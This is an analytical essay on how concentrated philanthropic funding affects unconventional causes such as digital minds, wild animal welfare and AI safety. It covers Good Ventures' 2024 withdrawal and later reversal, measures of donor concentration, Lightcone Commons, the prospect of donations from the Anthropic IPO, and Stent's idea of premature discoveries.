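Habryka next argued that the strange areas attracted other donors. He thought Jaan Tallinn and the technology entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb had started giving partly because the movement investigated neglected questions such as wild animal suffering and the copying of human minds into computers. If the movement dropped those questions, he argued, able people and large donors would lose interest. Moskovitz found it hard to believe that these donors depended on Open Philanthropy's grants, and thought a less strange movement might have built a much larger coalition. Neither man had data, and nobody keeps a record of the donors who stayed away. Both effects could be real, since the same idea can attract one rich person and repel another.

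Habryka also disputed the description of the policy as a narrower focus. Lightcone worked on AI safety, the subject Moskovitz most wanted to support, yet Open Philanthropy could not judge it on its effect on AI safety. Habryka called this a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions. He argued that AI risk was too complicated for a funder to decide in advance which conclusions researchers may reach. Moskovitz largely accepted the description and wrote that broad strokes had been necessary because he had no time to judge the cases one by one. Habryka was right that the foundation's statement, which referred to sub-causes and limited time, gave outsiders a misleadingly mild picture.

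Habryka then questioned whether Moskovitz needed to defend his grants at all. He argued that the public tolerates billionaires buying yachts without explanation, so a billionaire could fund odd research without answering for every project. The comparison seems weak, because grantees publish papers and invite speakers, and people may expect their funder to agree with what they say.

Moskovitz countered that Habryka could treat the episode as evidence of how attractive his community's ideas and behaviour were to people whose support he wanted, but seemed to have concluded that those people were wrong. Habryka agreed that he should change his mind to some extent. Moskovitz accepted Habryka's report that the decision had made people at Open Philanthropy more afraid to speak or act. He said he had not intended this and promised to reduce that fear if he could.

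### Why an intermediary doesn't remove the blame

One participant suggested that Good Ventures could support strange work by making a single large, unconditional gift to a legally independent organisation, which would choose the grants. If that organisation later funded something embarrassing, Good Ventures could truthfully say that it had no control over the decision.

Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing to his team, who told him he was being naive about how critics would respond. He had come to agree with them, and cited the example of Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. In 2019 the foundation gave a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin and did not vote in the recall election, but many people in the city thought of him as Boudin's backer and disliked him for it. He and his colleagues published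 a statement to correct the record, which he thought helped only a little.

An intermediary therefore changes who makes the decision without reliably changing whom people blame for it. A donor with Moskovitz's worries would be worse off, because he would still suffer the non-financial harm from each bad grant but could no longer prevent it. Habryka agreed that Good Ventures would still be answerable for whatever such an endowment funded, but he favoured one anyway because it would create a funder who could disagree with Moskovitz. He disliked using extra layers to hide an association, which he thought would leave everyone with less trust. Moskovitz said he might return to the proposal in some years if the field found no other donors.

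The Boudin episode is a single case, and politics may have made it unusually bad. A district attorney's opponents have a strong interest in finding out who paid his supporters, whereas a philosopher who studies machine consciousness has few enemies of that kind. Moskovitz is also famous and was easy to identify. A private fund may protect a donor whose name never becomes public, but that protection comes from secrecy and would end if a journalist published the name.

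Some participants doubted that moving the work to other donors would protect anyone else. One argued that a new funder might care less than Moskovitz about the movement's image and so support projects that embarrassed it more, and that news articles about effective altruism would mention those projects whoever had paid for them. Moskovitz answered that spreading the grants among several funders sometimes reduces some of the risks, and that public relations was only one of those risks. Several funders can also share the work of choosing grants, persuading people and answering critics, which was the relief he most wanted.

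### Who replaced the money

The research organisation Rethink Priorities had the clearest losses. Good Ventures' grants for farmed invertebrates and wild animals had supported much of the organisation's work in those fields over the previous 18 months, including studies of shrimp and farmed insects. In its request to donors late that year, Rethink Priorities (2024) said the foundation's exit from farmed invertebrates made it a challenge to sustain some of this work.

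According to a comment from someone at Rethink Priorities, the Navigation Fund, another philanthropic funder, had agreed to sustain the organisation's insect welfare research through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals still had no secure funding. The commenter also thought that Rethink Priorities had lost significant money for research on digital sentience, but called this estimate speculative. The organisation had raised some money to replace this loss, but had no long-term commitments. So even where it found a new donor, it had replaced a funder that might have stayed for many years with promises of a year or two.

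Open Philanthropy continued to support Rethink Priorities. *Rethink Priorities General Support* (2024) records a $2.1 million grant for programmes including animal welfare. Rethink Priorities later set a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026 and announced both an AI Cognition Initiative and a fund for neglected animals. Good Ventures' withdrawal therefore hurt particular lines of research, but the organisation survived and remained interested in them. A group that worked only on wild animals or digital minds would have been in far more danger.

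Lightcone turned to the public for donations. Habryka told LessWrong readers that the site and the conference venue needed about $3 million for the next 12 months, and that changes in funding had made readers' support more important than in any previous year. By one count, the campaign had raised more than $1.6 million. Lightcone could raise money this way because thousands of people used its website every day, an audience few new research areas have.

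One participant in the 2024 discussion thought a funder owes its grantees extra time when it leaves a whole area. The grantees all approach the same few remaining donors at once, much as a mass layoff, unlike a single job loss, leaves hundreds of people with the same skills looking for work at the same time. Good Ventures' hope that other donors would step in was reasonable, but those donors would need time to learn the field while every group in it was asking them for money.

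Much of the replacement funding for digital minds came through Longview Philanthropy, first through its 2025 consortium and then through its 2026 call. The 2026 call offered project grants (typically of up to $2 million), research fellowships, and stipends for people who wanted to spend a few months to a year moving into the field. Applicants could propose new organisations, mentorship programmes, studies of how the law should treat AI systems, or experiments on whether these systems can report their own internal states.

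The call also covered message development, surveys of public opinion and help for experts who could speak credibly about conscious AI. This is close to the communications work Moskovitz had hoped another funder would take on. Longview preferred rigorous, open-minded work to advocacy for a particular view, which should also make the grants easier to defend. It estimated that research on which features are associated with sentience, and whether AI systems have them, should be at least ten times larger, though it had some reason to say so because it was recruiting applicants.

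Some of this money has reached universities. Longview supports the Artificial Consciousness Initiative, a three-year pilot project at the University of Toronto that was due to start in autumn 2026. Four philosophers lead the project, which will fund a postdoctoral researcher, workshops and a speaker series on questions such as how anyone could tell whether an AI system is conscious. EA Funds, which distributes donations from many people, is also launching a Transformative AI Fund that will consider work on digital sentience, although it expects such grants to be a small minority.

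Digital minds was the only excluded area that Open Philanthropy named publicly, and it seems to have attracted replacement funders more easily than wild animal welfare did. Berger's invitation may have helped, but AI was also becoming more capable and prominent during those two years, which would have drawn donors anyway.

### The reopening in October 2025

On October 1, 2025, about fifteen months after the exit, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again willing to support its recommendations on digital minds. The foundation would also consider more right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-run future, case by case. Open Philanthropy did not mention wild animals, invertebrates or the rationality community in the announcement.

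The item on AI policy bears on an earlier dispute over Habryka's claim that Open Philanthropy was very hesitant to fund right-leaning work in the United States. Another participant had flatly called the claim false, and others pointed to past grants, including one in 2021 to a criminal justice centre at the American Conservative Union. Open Philanthropy had therefore funded such work in the past, but its rules may have changed by 2024. If Good Ventures became open to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy in 2025, it had presumably been less open before, so Habryka was at least partly right.

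Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the change. It did not consider the change huge, because it was working with more donors and could already find money for promising projects that didn't suit Good Ventures. Moskovitz's explanation would predict the reversal, because other funders had begun to share the work of choosing and defending digital minds grants, so each grant would take less of his attention. The public-relations explanation would also predict it, since AI companies had begun to take the subject seriously and it had become less embarrassing. The reversal fits least well with the idea that Good Ventures had considered digital minds research and found it worthless, unless the foundation changed its mind about that too.

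Fifteen months is a long time for a researcher to go without a salary, even if it is short for a foundation. Someone who finished a doctorate in the summer of 2024 and hoped to study AI welfare might have taken another job before Good Ventures reopened the area, and might not return even if offered a grant later.

### A conventional area that lost its fund

Coefficient Giving has also stopped funding forecasting, a field few people find strange. Its Forecasting Fund paid for work to estimate the chances of future events and check those estimates against what happened. These methods are well established in finance and sport, and Coefficient Giving uses them to test its own grantmakers' judgement.

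The fund had recently invited proposals for AI systems that could make better forecasts or help people reason soundly. Under Coefficient Giving's *[Closed] Request for Proposals*, it planned to distribute $8 million to $10 million, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Applications closed in early February 2026, and on February 25 Coefficient announced that it was winding the fund down. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received but expected to support fewer of them than planned. The fund became inactive on March 30, although Coefficient still makes its most important forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund.

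Coefficient has not published its reasons for the closure. Embarrassment about funding forecasting research is unlikely to be one, since Coefficient forecasts the results of its own grants. Some people who followed the field thought the money had done too little good, and at least one welcomed the decision. Coefficient reopened an unconventional area and closed a conventional one within five months.

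Forecasting researchers had already lost funders this way. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* announced that a small research group was winding down its activity. In the discussion of the notice, someone from the group recalled that the FTX Future Fund, and later Coefficient's Forecasting Fund, had been interested in its kind of work, but "both closed fairly quickly". Most of the remaining funders in effective altruism were focusing on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risk. The group had struggled to raise money even though it usually asked for much less than $1 million.

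## What happens when a field depends on one donor

The forecasting group QURI had very few people to ask for money, although the largest donor in its field gives hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Funder concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from one or a few donors. When it is high, an idea can go unfunded even if most people in the field think well of it.

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index. For a field of research, this means squaring each donor's share of the money and adding up the squares:

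H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

If four donors supply 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent of a field's money, the index is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42. It equals 1 when one donor supplies all the money and 1/n when n donors give equal amounts. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration. Here that number is about 2.4, although the field has four donors.

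The squares matter because they determine how much a field's income can vary. Suppose each donor independently has a 10 percent chance of leaving in a given year. The field then expects to lose 10 percent of its money, however the shares are divided. But the variance of the loss is 0.1 × 0.9 × H, so it rises in proportion to the index. With the four donors above, the field has a 10 percent chance of losing more than half its money in one year, because this happens whenever the largest donor leaves, compared with about 0.9 percent for a field with five equal donors.

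Published totals allow only a rough estimate of the index for AI safety. In 2025 Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical AI safety, Longview Philanthropy directed over $50 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million. If these were the whole field, the shares would be about 65, 21 and 14 percent, and the index would be 0.49, close to the 0.5 of a field with two equal donors. The true figure could be higher, since Coefficient's total excludes its policy grants and the other two totals include grants outside AI safety, or lower, since the estimate leaves out companies, governments and smaller donors.

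Coefficient's lead over the Survival and Flourishing Fund seems to have grown. In 2024 Coefficient (then Open Philanthropy) spent $46 million on technical safety, 2.3 times the $19.86 million total given in the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In 2025 it spent 4.6 times as much as the fund. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, an unsigned reference page, gives a broader estimate of Coefficient's 2024 spending, $63.6 million, which would make the 2024 ratio 3.2.

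The funding data for digital minds are even sparser. Three funders backed the 2025 consortium, so the index for that programme was between 0.33 and nearly 1, depending on how they divided the cost. Good Ventures has since become a possible fourth funder, and it is rich enough to outspend the others.

The index also counts each donor as an independent decision-maker. In the example with four donors, suppose that the 20 percent donor and one of the 10 percent donors follow the largest donor's adviser. One set of people then decides where 90 percent of the money goes, and an index calculated by decision-maker rather than by donor would be 0.82 instead of 0.42.

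### How one refusal becomes a general refusal

When one donor supplies most of a field's money, that donor's mistakes tend to stand, because the other donors may be unable to pay for anything large. In a field with several donors of similar size, an applicant whom one of them misjudges can try another. Moskovitz's doubts about insect welfare would have mattered little to researchers if he had been one of ten comparable funders.

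Smaller donors may also copy the refusal. A donor with no staff can reasonably treat a rejection by a well-staffed grant adviser as evidence that the work is weak. That inference doesn't hold when the adviser's staff liked the work but the donor they advise had no time to defend it. Because Good Ventures didn't publish a full list of the areas it was leaving, other donors often couldn't tell which of these reasons was behind a refusal.

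When Berger announced the 2024 withdrawal, he wrote that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes. He said more donors would make the field more stable, both because the money would come from more places and because Good Ventures would spend less time and energy on being the dominant funder, which might make it less likely to withdraw.

### Fear among grantees

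A dominant donor can silence people without threatening anyone. Suppose a research group with a budget of $1 million thinks that criticising a donor in public carries a 5 percent chance of losing that donor's support. If the donor supplies 10 percent of the budget, the expected loss is $5,000. If the donor supplies 60 percent, the expected loss is $30,000, and losing the donor would probably close the group. The same calculation applies to pursuing a strange research question that the donor might dislike.

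This is a chilling effect, in which people avoid saying or doing something permissible because they fear the consequences. Habryka reported one among Open Philanthropy's staff after the 2024 decision, and Moskovitz took his word for it. Moskovitz added that, as far as he knew, nobody had lost a job over it, and that many of the staff agreed with Habryka rather than with him. So the donor wanted his advisers to keep their own opinions, but some of them apparently became more careful anyway.

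The participants disagreed about how common discontent was. One had never seen anyone except Habryka express frustration with Moskovitz. Another replied that grantees mostly saw Moskovitz, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy as a single source of money. This commenter had heard a lot of frustration with Open Philanthropy over the years, along with a lot of praise, and had put considerable effort into criticising it in public.

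Such open criticism shows that the fear was far from total. But Habryka had less to lose than most people who still depended on Good Ventures' money, because his organisation had already become ineligible for it. A lack of public complaints is also weak evidence that grantees were content, since frightened grantees stay quiet too. An anonymous survey of grantees would be much better evidence than anything in the exchange.

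### Who pays first

Other donors may hold back because they assume the dominant donor is already funding the work. Even large funders make this mistake. Open Philanthropy delayed its work on lead poisoning partly because its staff thought another funder was already dealing with the problem.

Donors can also wait on purpose. A philanthropist gains by giving late, unlike an investor, whose early money buys a larger part of a company. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, which introduces a grant platform that Habryka's organisation launched in 2026, explains that a donor who lets others go first has more money left for the things only that donor cares about. If every donor reasons this way, they all wait for someone else to give first.

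Suppose a project costs $100,000 and each of two donors values it as much as $150,000 spent on their own favourite causes. If one donor pays alone, that donor gains $50,000 in value and the other gains the full $150,000. If both pay, they split the cost and each gains $100,000. Each would rather pay alone than see the project fail, but would most like the other to pay. If the two behave alike and can't make a deal, the stable outcome is for each to pay with probability one half. There is then a 25 percent chance that neither pays, although both wanted the project and either could have afforded it.

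When one donor is much richer than the others, the smaller donors expect it to pay for a cause and spend their own money elsewhere. This works well until the rich donor decides not to fund the cause and doesn't announce the decision. The cause can then lose its main funder before any other donor has learned anything about it.

### The dispute over earlier attempts to diversify

Habryka told Moskovitz that he had spent years on projects meant to bring in more funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, a quick-grant programme funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, and that Open Philanthropy had declined to support them. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy took six months to answer his last request and then told him, before he had explained how much money he needed, that it would support only his organisation's work on LessWrong. He stopped working on Lightspeed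 partly for that reason. He thought the discouragement did more harm than the missing money, though most of the discouragement came from casual conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them.

Another participant thought Open Philanthropy had been right to stay out. Tallinn was already giving his own money, they argued, so funding from Open Philanthropy would have turned his programmes into a way to regrant Good Ventures' money, and only an irrevocable endowment would have created an independent funder. Habryka answered that he had asked for money to build and run the system so that donors other than Tallinn could use it, not for money to give away. He accepted that leaving Tallinn to pay was "not a crazy decision".

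Moskovitz largely agreed with Habryka. He was sorry that Open Philanthropy might have discouraged Habryka, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time the field had lost. But Open Philanthropy's record is more mixed than Habryka's account suggests, because it also paid much of the operating cost of Longview Philanthropy, which advises other donors. It supported an adviser that resembled itself and turned down a system designed to let people with very different opinions give money away. A funder can make that choice without wanting to stay dominant, because people more easily see the merit of an organisation that works like their own.

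### FTX and MacArthur

For most of 2022 the field seemed to have a second major donor. The FTX Future Fund, funded by Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, opened that February and hoped to distribute between $100 million and $1 billion within the year. Its first open call drew about 1,700 applications, according to a comment by its chief executive in *Will FTX Fund publish results from their first round*. By September it had committed roughly $160 million. In November, as FTX collapsed, its entire staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

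Groups that had already received money from FTX also risked losing it, because the people managing FTX's bankruptcy tried to recover past donations for its creditors. Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. FTX also sued Habryka's organisation, and he later said the lawsuit was one reason it was hard to keep running Lightspeed Grants, which was trying to find other donors.

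Moskovitz wrote that "it felt like plurality was happening" when FTX appeared, and that he became fixated on the shortage of donors once it was gone. One participant had argued at the time that two funders weren't enough. Moskovitz replied that he had seen FTX as momentum towards more donors, but no longer felt that more were coming.

The two funders were also less independent than their separate fortunes suggested. The Future Fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had helped investigate the 2019 s-risk grant as a program officer at Open Philanthropy. If he had found an idea unconvincing there, it was unlikely to do much better at the Future Fund.

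Even a conventional field is vulnerable when it depends heavily on one donor, as the MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security shows. MacArthur had been the largest private funder of work on nuclear dangers, and estimates of its share range from about a third to almost half. In 2021, after an outside evaluation found little prospect of reaching its programme's central goal of eliminating the materials used to make nuclear bombs, it announced that it would leave. It made final grants of around $30 million and had left by the end of 2023. Russia invaded Ukraine in the meantime, so the field was losing its main private donor while many people were coming to think that the risk of nuclear war was rising.

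Replacement funding has been slow to arrive. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that a group of funders received nearly 500 applications for 12 grants worth $5.44 million in total, less than a fifth of MacArthur's parting gift. The success rate of about 2.4 percent suggests that plenty of researchers were looking for money, though it is limited evidence because open calls attract many weak proposals.

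MacArthur gave its grantees more than two years of warning, while FTX's grantees had none. Nuclear researchers could also turn to universities and governments that had taken their subject seriously since the 1940s. A group that studies digital minds or s-risks would have few such alternatives, so a donor's exit could damage it more, even with as much warning.

### What more donors would change

If each of n independent donors backs a cause with probability p, the chance that at least one of them backs it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula that underlies the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each donor has a 20 percent chance of backing a good but strange cause and a 5 percent chance of backing a harmful one. With five independent donors, the good cause has a 67 percent chance of getting a first grant (1 − 0.8⁵), and the harmful one has a 23 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵).

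| Who decides | Good cause gets a first grant | Harmful cause gets a first grant |
|---|---|---|
| One donor | 20% | 5% |
| Five donors who always share one judgement | 20% | 5% |
| Five donors who share a judgement half the time | 44% | 14% |
| Five independent donors | 67% | 23% |

Both figures are lower if the donors' judgements are correlated. Adding four donors who all follow the first donor's adviser gives strange causes no extra chance of funding, although it may protect existing grantees if one donor's fortune disappears. Adding independent donors makes good causes much more likely to be funded, but it also makes harmful ones more likely to be funded. In this example, a single donor is four times as likely to back a good cause as a harmful one, while the group of five is only about three times as likely.

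Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful grant could do. If good and harmful causes are equally common, five independent donors do better than one unless a harmful grant does more than about 2.7 times as much damage as a good grant does good. Most research on digital minds probably falls well below that limit, but a project that could help somebody build a dangerous pathogen exceeds it. The formula covers only first grants, so it doesn't account for small donors who can start a cause but can't keep it going.

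Moskovitz and Tallinn clearly have different priorities, even when they choose from the same round of applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Moskovitz as a second funder beside Tallinn in its 2026 round, and several organisations receive money from both. FAR AI, a safety research group, got $771,000 from Moskovitz and $7,000 from Tallinn, excluding supplementary sums. The Foresight Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, got $769,000 from Tallinn and $51,000 from Moskovitz. Tallinn is the only funder listed for the French Center for AI Safety.

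### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's new platform is the most direct attempt to solve the waiting game. In the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, he offers donors who give away more than $100,000 a year a shared pool of applications and evaluators, with quarterly grant rounds. It uses the S-Process, which Tallinn's fund developed to rank grants by the value of the next dollar, but lets many funders take part at once.

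Each funder enters an order of preference. For example, a funder might pay for project Alpha until the next dollar would do as much good at project Beta, then fund both. Evaluators also enter their preferences, and funders can delegate some or all of their budget by ranking evaluators as well as projects. When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away that round.

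Suppose Ann is giving away $10 million and Ben $5 million, and Ann wants a project to have up to $100,000 while Ben wants it to have up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, so Ann pays about $66,700 and Ben about $33,300. Ben also pays the remaining $50,000. If either of them changes a budget or a preference, the other sees the new allocation and can respond. The round closes only when every funder approves their own final list. Funders then have two months to send the money, and Habryka bars anyone who doesn't from future rounds.

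Funders are still tempted to wait for others to pay. If Ann pretended to have no interest in the project, Ben would pay for all of it and she would save $66,700. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that funders can game the system to some extent, but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. He writes about AI and was one of the first round's evaluators, who earn 2 percent of the money that funders give on their recommendations. The platform takes another 3 percent.

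No funder or evaluator can veto anyone else's grant. This helps unconventional causes, since an idea needs only one willing funder, but it leaves the field with the higher risk of harmful grants shown in the last row of the table. Funders can also give chosen people a budget for immediate grants. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it at least that much, the first $10,000 goes back into their budget. Unlike the waiting game, this rewards people for finding good projects early.

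Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. He tentatively listed $10 million from Tallinn, about $5 million from Moskovitz, about $2 million each from the Long Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, at least $5 million from two anonymous donors, and $300,000 from two smaller ones. The index for that list is about 0.25, the same as if four donors gave equal amounts. Moskovitz is the most surprising name, because Good Ventures had made Habryka's organisation ineligible for its grants two years before.

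The list was more fragile than its index suggests. Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on $10 million from other funders, a sensible way to stop them from waiting for him. The others had tentatively planned to give about $14.3 million, including about $5 million from Moskovitz. Without him they would have had about $9.3 million, too little to meet the condition. His departure could therefore have cost the round about $15 million, three times his own contribution. Lightcone Commons has since decided the first round's grants. The best test of the platform is how many went to projects that both Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's own fund had passed over.

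The people who judge the applications also overlap. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, were both evaluators for Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. Caleb Parikh, another evaluator, manages both the Long Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, which Habryka lists as two funders. Most of the confirmed evaluators are known for their views on AI risk, so an unusual idea has a better chance with them if it is about AI risk than if it is about shrimp.

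A shortage of time has the same effect. Mowshowitz reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had over 200 applications even after filtering, and that evaluators were supposed to spend about 30 hours on it. That allows about nine minutes per application, though Mowshowitz often spent far longer. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip applications outside their interests, and he planned to do so. Familiar subjects should get better attention as a result, but an unfamiliar one could go unread unless a funder brings an evaluator who cares about it.

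### Money from the AI boom

A much larger change began on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many of its 5,300 employees will become millionaires, and the company matches their gifts of shares. KSL also cites an estimate that leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving, more than 200 times what Coefficient spent on technical AI safety in 2025.

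Little of this money is available yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, a Chinese-language report, notes that the company's listing documents describe the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, with no settled dates or recipients. It puts the pledges at about $150 billion, nearly $40 billion more than KSL does, presumably because it used a higher share price. The estimates vary too much for a charity to base its budget on them.

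Several thousand new donors could in principle make the field's money far less concentrated. Coefficient expects to grow, but Berger told an audience in July that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Cameron Meyer Shorb, director of the Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that funds research on wild animal welfare, expects quite a bit of new support for animal advocacy and thinks midsize donors will matter a lot. His cause was among those that lost Good Ventures' funding in 2024, so he has good reason to hope for smaller, less prominent funders.

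Still, Shorb thinks relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more than knowing the employees themselves. A busy engineer with a sudden fortune is likely to ask an adviser what to do, and few advisers know this field. Mowshowitz fears that much of the new money will go to safe, easily explained choices and to bureaucratic regranting organisations that "make correlated mistakes". In the formula, a thousand employees who use the same three advisers count as closer to three donors than to a thousand.

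Wealth from AI does not lead people to unconventional causes either. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits that work on community services, the arts and local journalism. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*, a $10 million programme backed by ten philanthropies, covers education, labour and the humanities. These may be excellent grants, but they also show that a field can gain many funders who work on AI without gaining one who would consider a proposal about machine suffering.

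The new donors also share a financial risk. Suppose ten equal donors support a field, so the index is 0.10, but seven of them hold their wealth in AI companies. For the risk of a crash in AI shares, those seven count as one donor with 70 percent of the money, and the index becomes 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. If AI shares fell by 60 percent, the field's donors could lose about two fifths of their combined wealth at once. Older donors are partly exposed too, since Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic.

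The harm from a crash in donors' shares would depend on its cause. If shares fell because AI had stopped improving, the dangers that worry AI safety researchers would become less urgent as the money shrank. If they fell because an AI system had caused a disaster, or because governments had halted development after one, researchers would lose funding when they had the most work to do. Donors can reduce this risk by selling some of their shares early and putting the proceeds into a charitable fund, though they may miss later gains.

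Donors tied to AI companies may also have reputational worries that Moskovitz never had. An Anthropic employee who pays for research on whether Claude can suffer could embarrass the company, whose business depends on running Claude millions of times a day. A grant to campaigners who want to halt AI development might be even harder to explain at work. These donors might avoid conclusions that would cost their company money. But Anthropic has studied the possible welfare of its own models since 2025, so its employees may find the subject less strange than most rich people do.

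The founders can't easily distance themselves from the company. They share control of 50.1 percent of the votes through a special class of stock, and World Journal reports that they could keep this control even after giving away 98 percent of their ordinary shares. For as long as they run Anthropic, a journalist could describe any controversial grant they make as the company's. The company also plans to give 5 percent of its shares to its own charitable fund. Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*, a Swedish report, describes a promise that the fund will not pay for political donations or lobbying. The rule prevents an obvious abuse, but an organisation lobbying for stricter AI laws will have to find other funding for that work.

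Moskovitz and Tuna tried to address their conflict of interest in 2025 by moving their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, so they no longer stand to profit from it personally. But the nonprofit will have more to give if Anthropic does well, so it would still risk part of its endowment by supporting work that could hurt the company.

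## When a cause comes too early

Even a donor with plenty of money and no fear of ridicule may turn down an unconventional AI cause because it is "too early". The donor may mean that nobody can do the work well yet, for example because the AI systems researchers would need to study don't exist. The donor may instead mean that researchers could do the work now, but the people who would have to act on it aren't ready to listen. Or the donor may expect later researchers to do the same work better, and so see little harm in waiting.

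The right response depends on why the cause is too early. If nobody can do the work yet, a donor can pay for the missing tools or concepts. If the audience isn't ready, researchers can try to explain the idea in terms the audience already accepts. Waiting for better researchers makes sense only if the problem will still be open when they arrive.

### Discoveries ahead of their time

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent defined a discovery as premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to what scientists generally accept. Scientists may fail to use such a discovery even though they have heard of it and don't distrust it.

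Stent's main example was the 1944 finding by Oswald Avery and two colleagues that DNA carries hereditary information in bacteria. Most scientists thought DNA repeated the same four units in a regular order, so it seemed too monotonous to carry information. According to Stent, geneticists knew about Avery's result but could not do much with it. By 1950 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units differ between species. Opinion changed within months of a 1952 finding by Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80 percent of the virus's DNA enters the cell and at least 80 percent of its protein stays outside.

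People can also reject an idea when its author has good evidence for it. Between 1914 and 1916 the chemist Michael Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solids, with strong experimental evidence. It conflicted with new discoveries about electrical forces, and leading scientists thought it ridiculous. Polanyi believed that defending it would have ended his career if he had not also published more acceptable work. Yet he later thought his critics had behaved properly, because scientists who took every contrary claim seriously would have no time for anything else. Hook (2021), in *Scientific Dissent*, agrees and advises people with premature claims to look for a connection to accepted knowledge.

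Stent thought scientists could apply his test to current claims as well as past ones. In his time, some psychologists said they had transferred memories between animals by injecting tissue extracts. Few brain researchers bothered to check, and Stent thought this was reasonable, because even a true result would not have connected to anything they knew. The claim that a particular chatbot is conscious fails the test today, since no generally accepted theory connects the workings of a computer program to experience. Research on how a company should act while nobody can tell whether its chatbot is conscious comes closer to passing, because lawyers and regulators already deal with uncertain harms.

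The main objection to Stent's account is that geneticists had not neglected Avery's work. Glass (1974), in *The Long Neglect of Genetic Discoveries and the Criterion of Prematurity*, recalled a 1946 symposium at which Avery's group presented further results. The audience was very interested, but some worried that a trace of protein in the samples might be causing the effect. By 1951 researchers had repeated the effect with another trait and in other species of bacteria. Glass thought eight years was a short time to overturn a central belief of genetics. He accepted Stent's test for older cases such as Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which biologists neglected for 35 years.

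Avery's paper also helped produce the knowledge it supposedly had to wait for. According to the National Library of Medicine's *After the Discovery*, Chargaff read Avery's paper and moved his laboratory from studying fats bound to proteins to studying nucleic acids. A funder who had refused to support DNA research until its chemistry was better understood might have delayed that understanding.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg also tried to build on Avery's result. In *Reply to H. V. Wyatt* (Lederberg, 1972), he described an early attempt to change a mould's heredity with DNA. The attempt failed, and he did not think it worth reporting, but the same methods later helped him discover that bacteria can exchange genes.

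Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, argued that people can recognise prematurity only in retrospect. They also described the opposite, "postmature" discoveries that scientists could have made and understood much earlier. Their example was gene exchange in bacteria, which Lederberg observed in May 1946, about two months after joining Edward Tatum's laboratory at Yale, though the experiment had been technically possible by 1908. Bacteriologists had assumed that bacteria reproduce only by dividing, and they regarded experiments on bacterial variation as error-prone and disreputable. Zuckerman and Lederberg thought that the people who try such risky experiments are mostly established scientists, whose careers can survive a failure, and outsiders with little to lose. Lederberg had little to lose because he was a medical student and didn't need a publishable thesis.

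Stent's test therefore helps identify what a strange claim lacks, but it is poor evidence that a funder should wait. A funder who judges a subject to be too early may be as mistaken as the bacteriologists were.

### Ord's case for building a field first

Whether to wait for better researchers is easier to analyse. In a 2014 essay, Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked when people should do different kinds of work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.

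His main reason for delaying work was that people see distant problems poorly, which he called nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe and then learn that another danger mattered more, that the hard part of the problem was somewhere else, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. A person who starts later can avoid some of these mistakes.

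Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. Course setting is one, because a movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course soon. Self-improvement, such as training and better organisation, brings benefits for longer if it comes first. Early recruits can recruit others, so Ord thought an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. Some research also has to be done in sequence, which is a reason to start early, but he was least sure how much this mattered.

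Ord thought specific research done now could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. In a survey he cited, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050. He therefore expected it to be 25 to 35 years away, and favoured doing recruitment and strategy first and most technical research later.

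He made exceptions for early research that attracts academics, keeps supporters interested or shows whether a risk is credible. These exceptions matter a lot for an unconventional cause, because its advocates have little to show a donor until the field has results.

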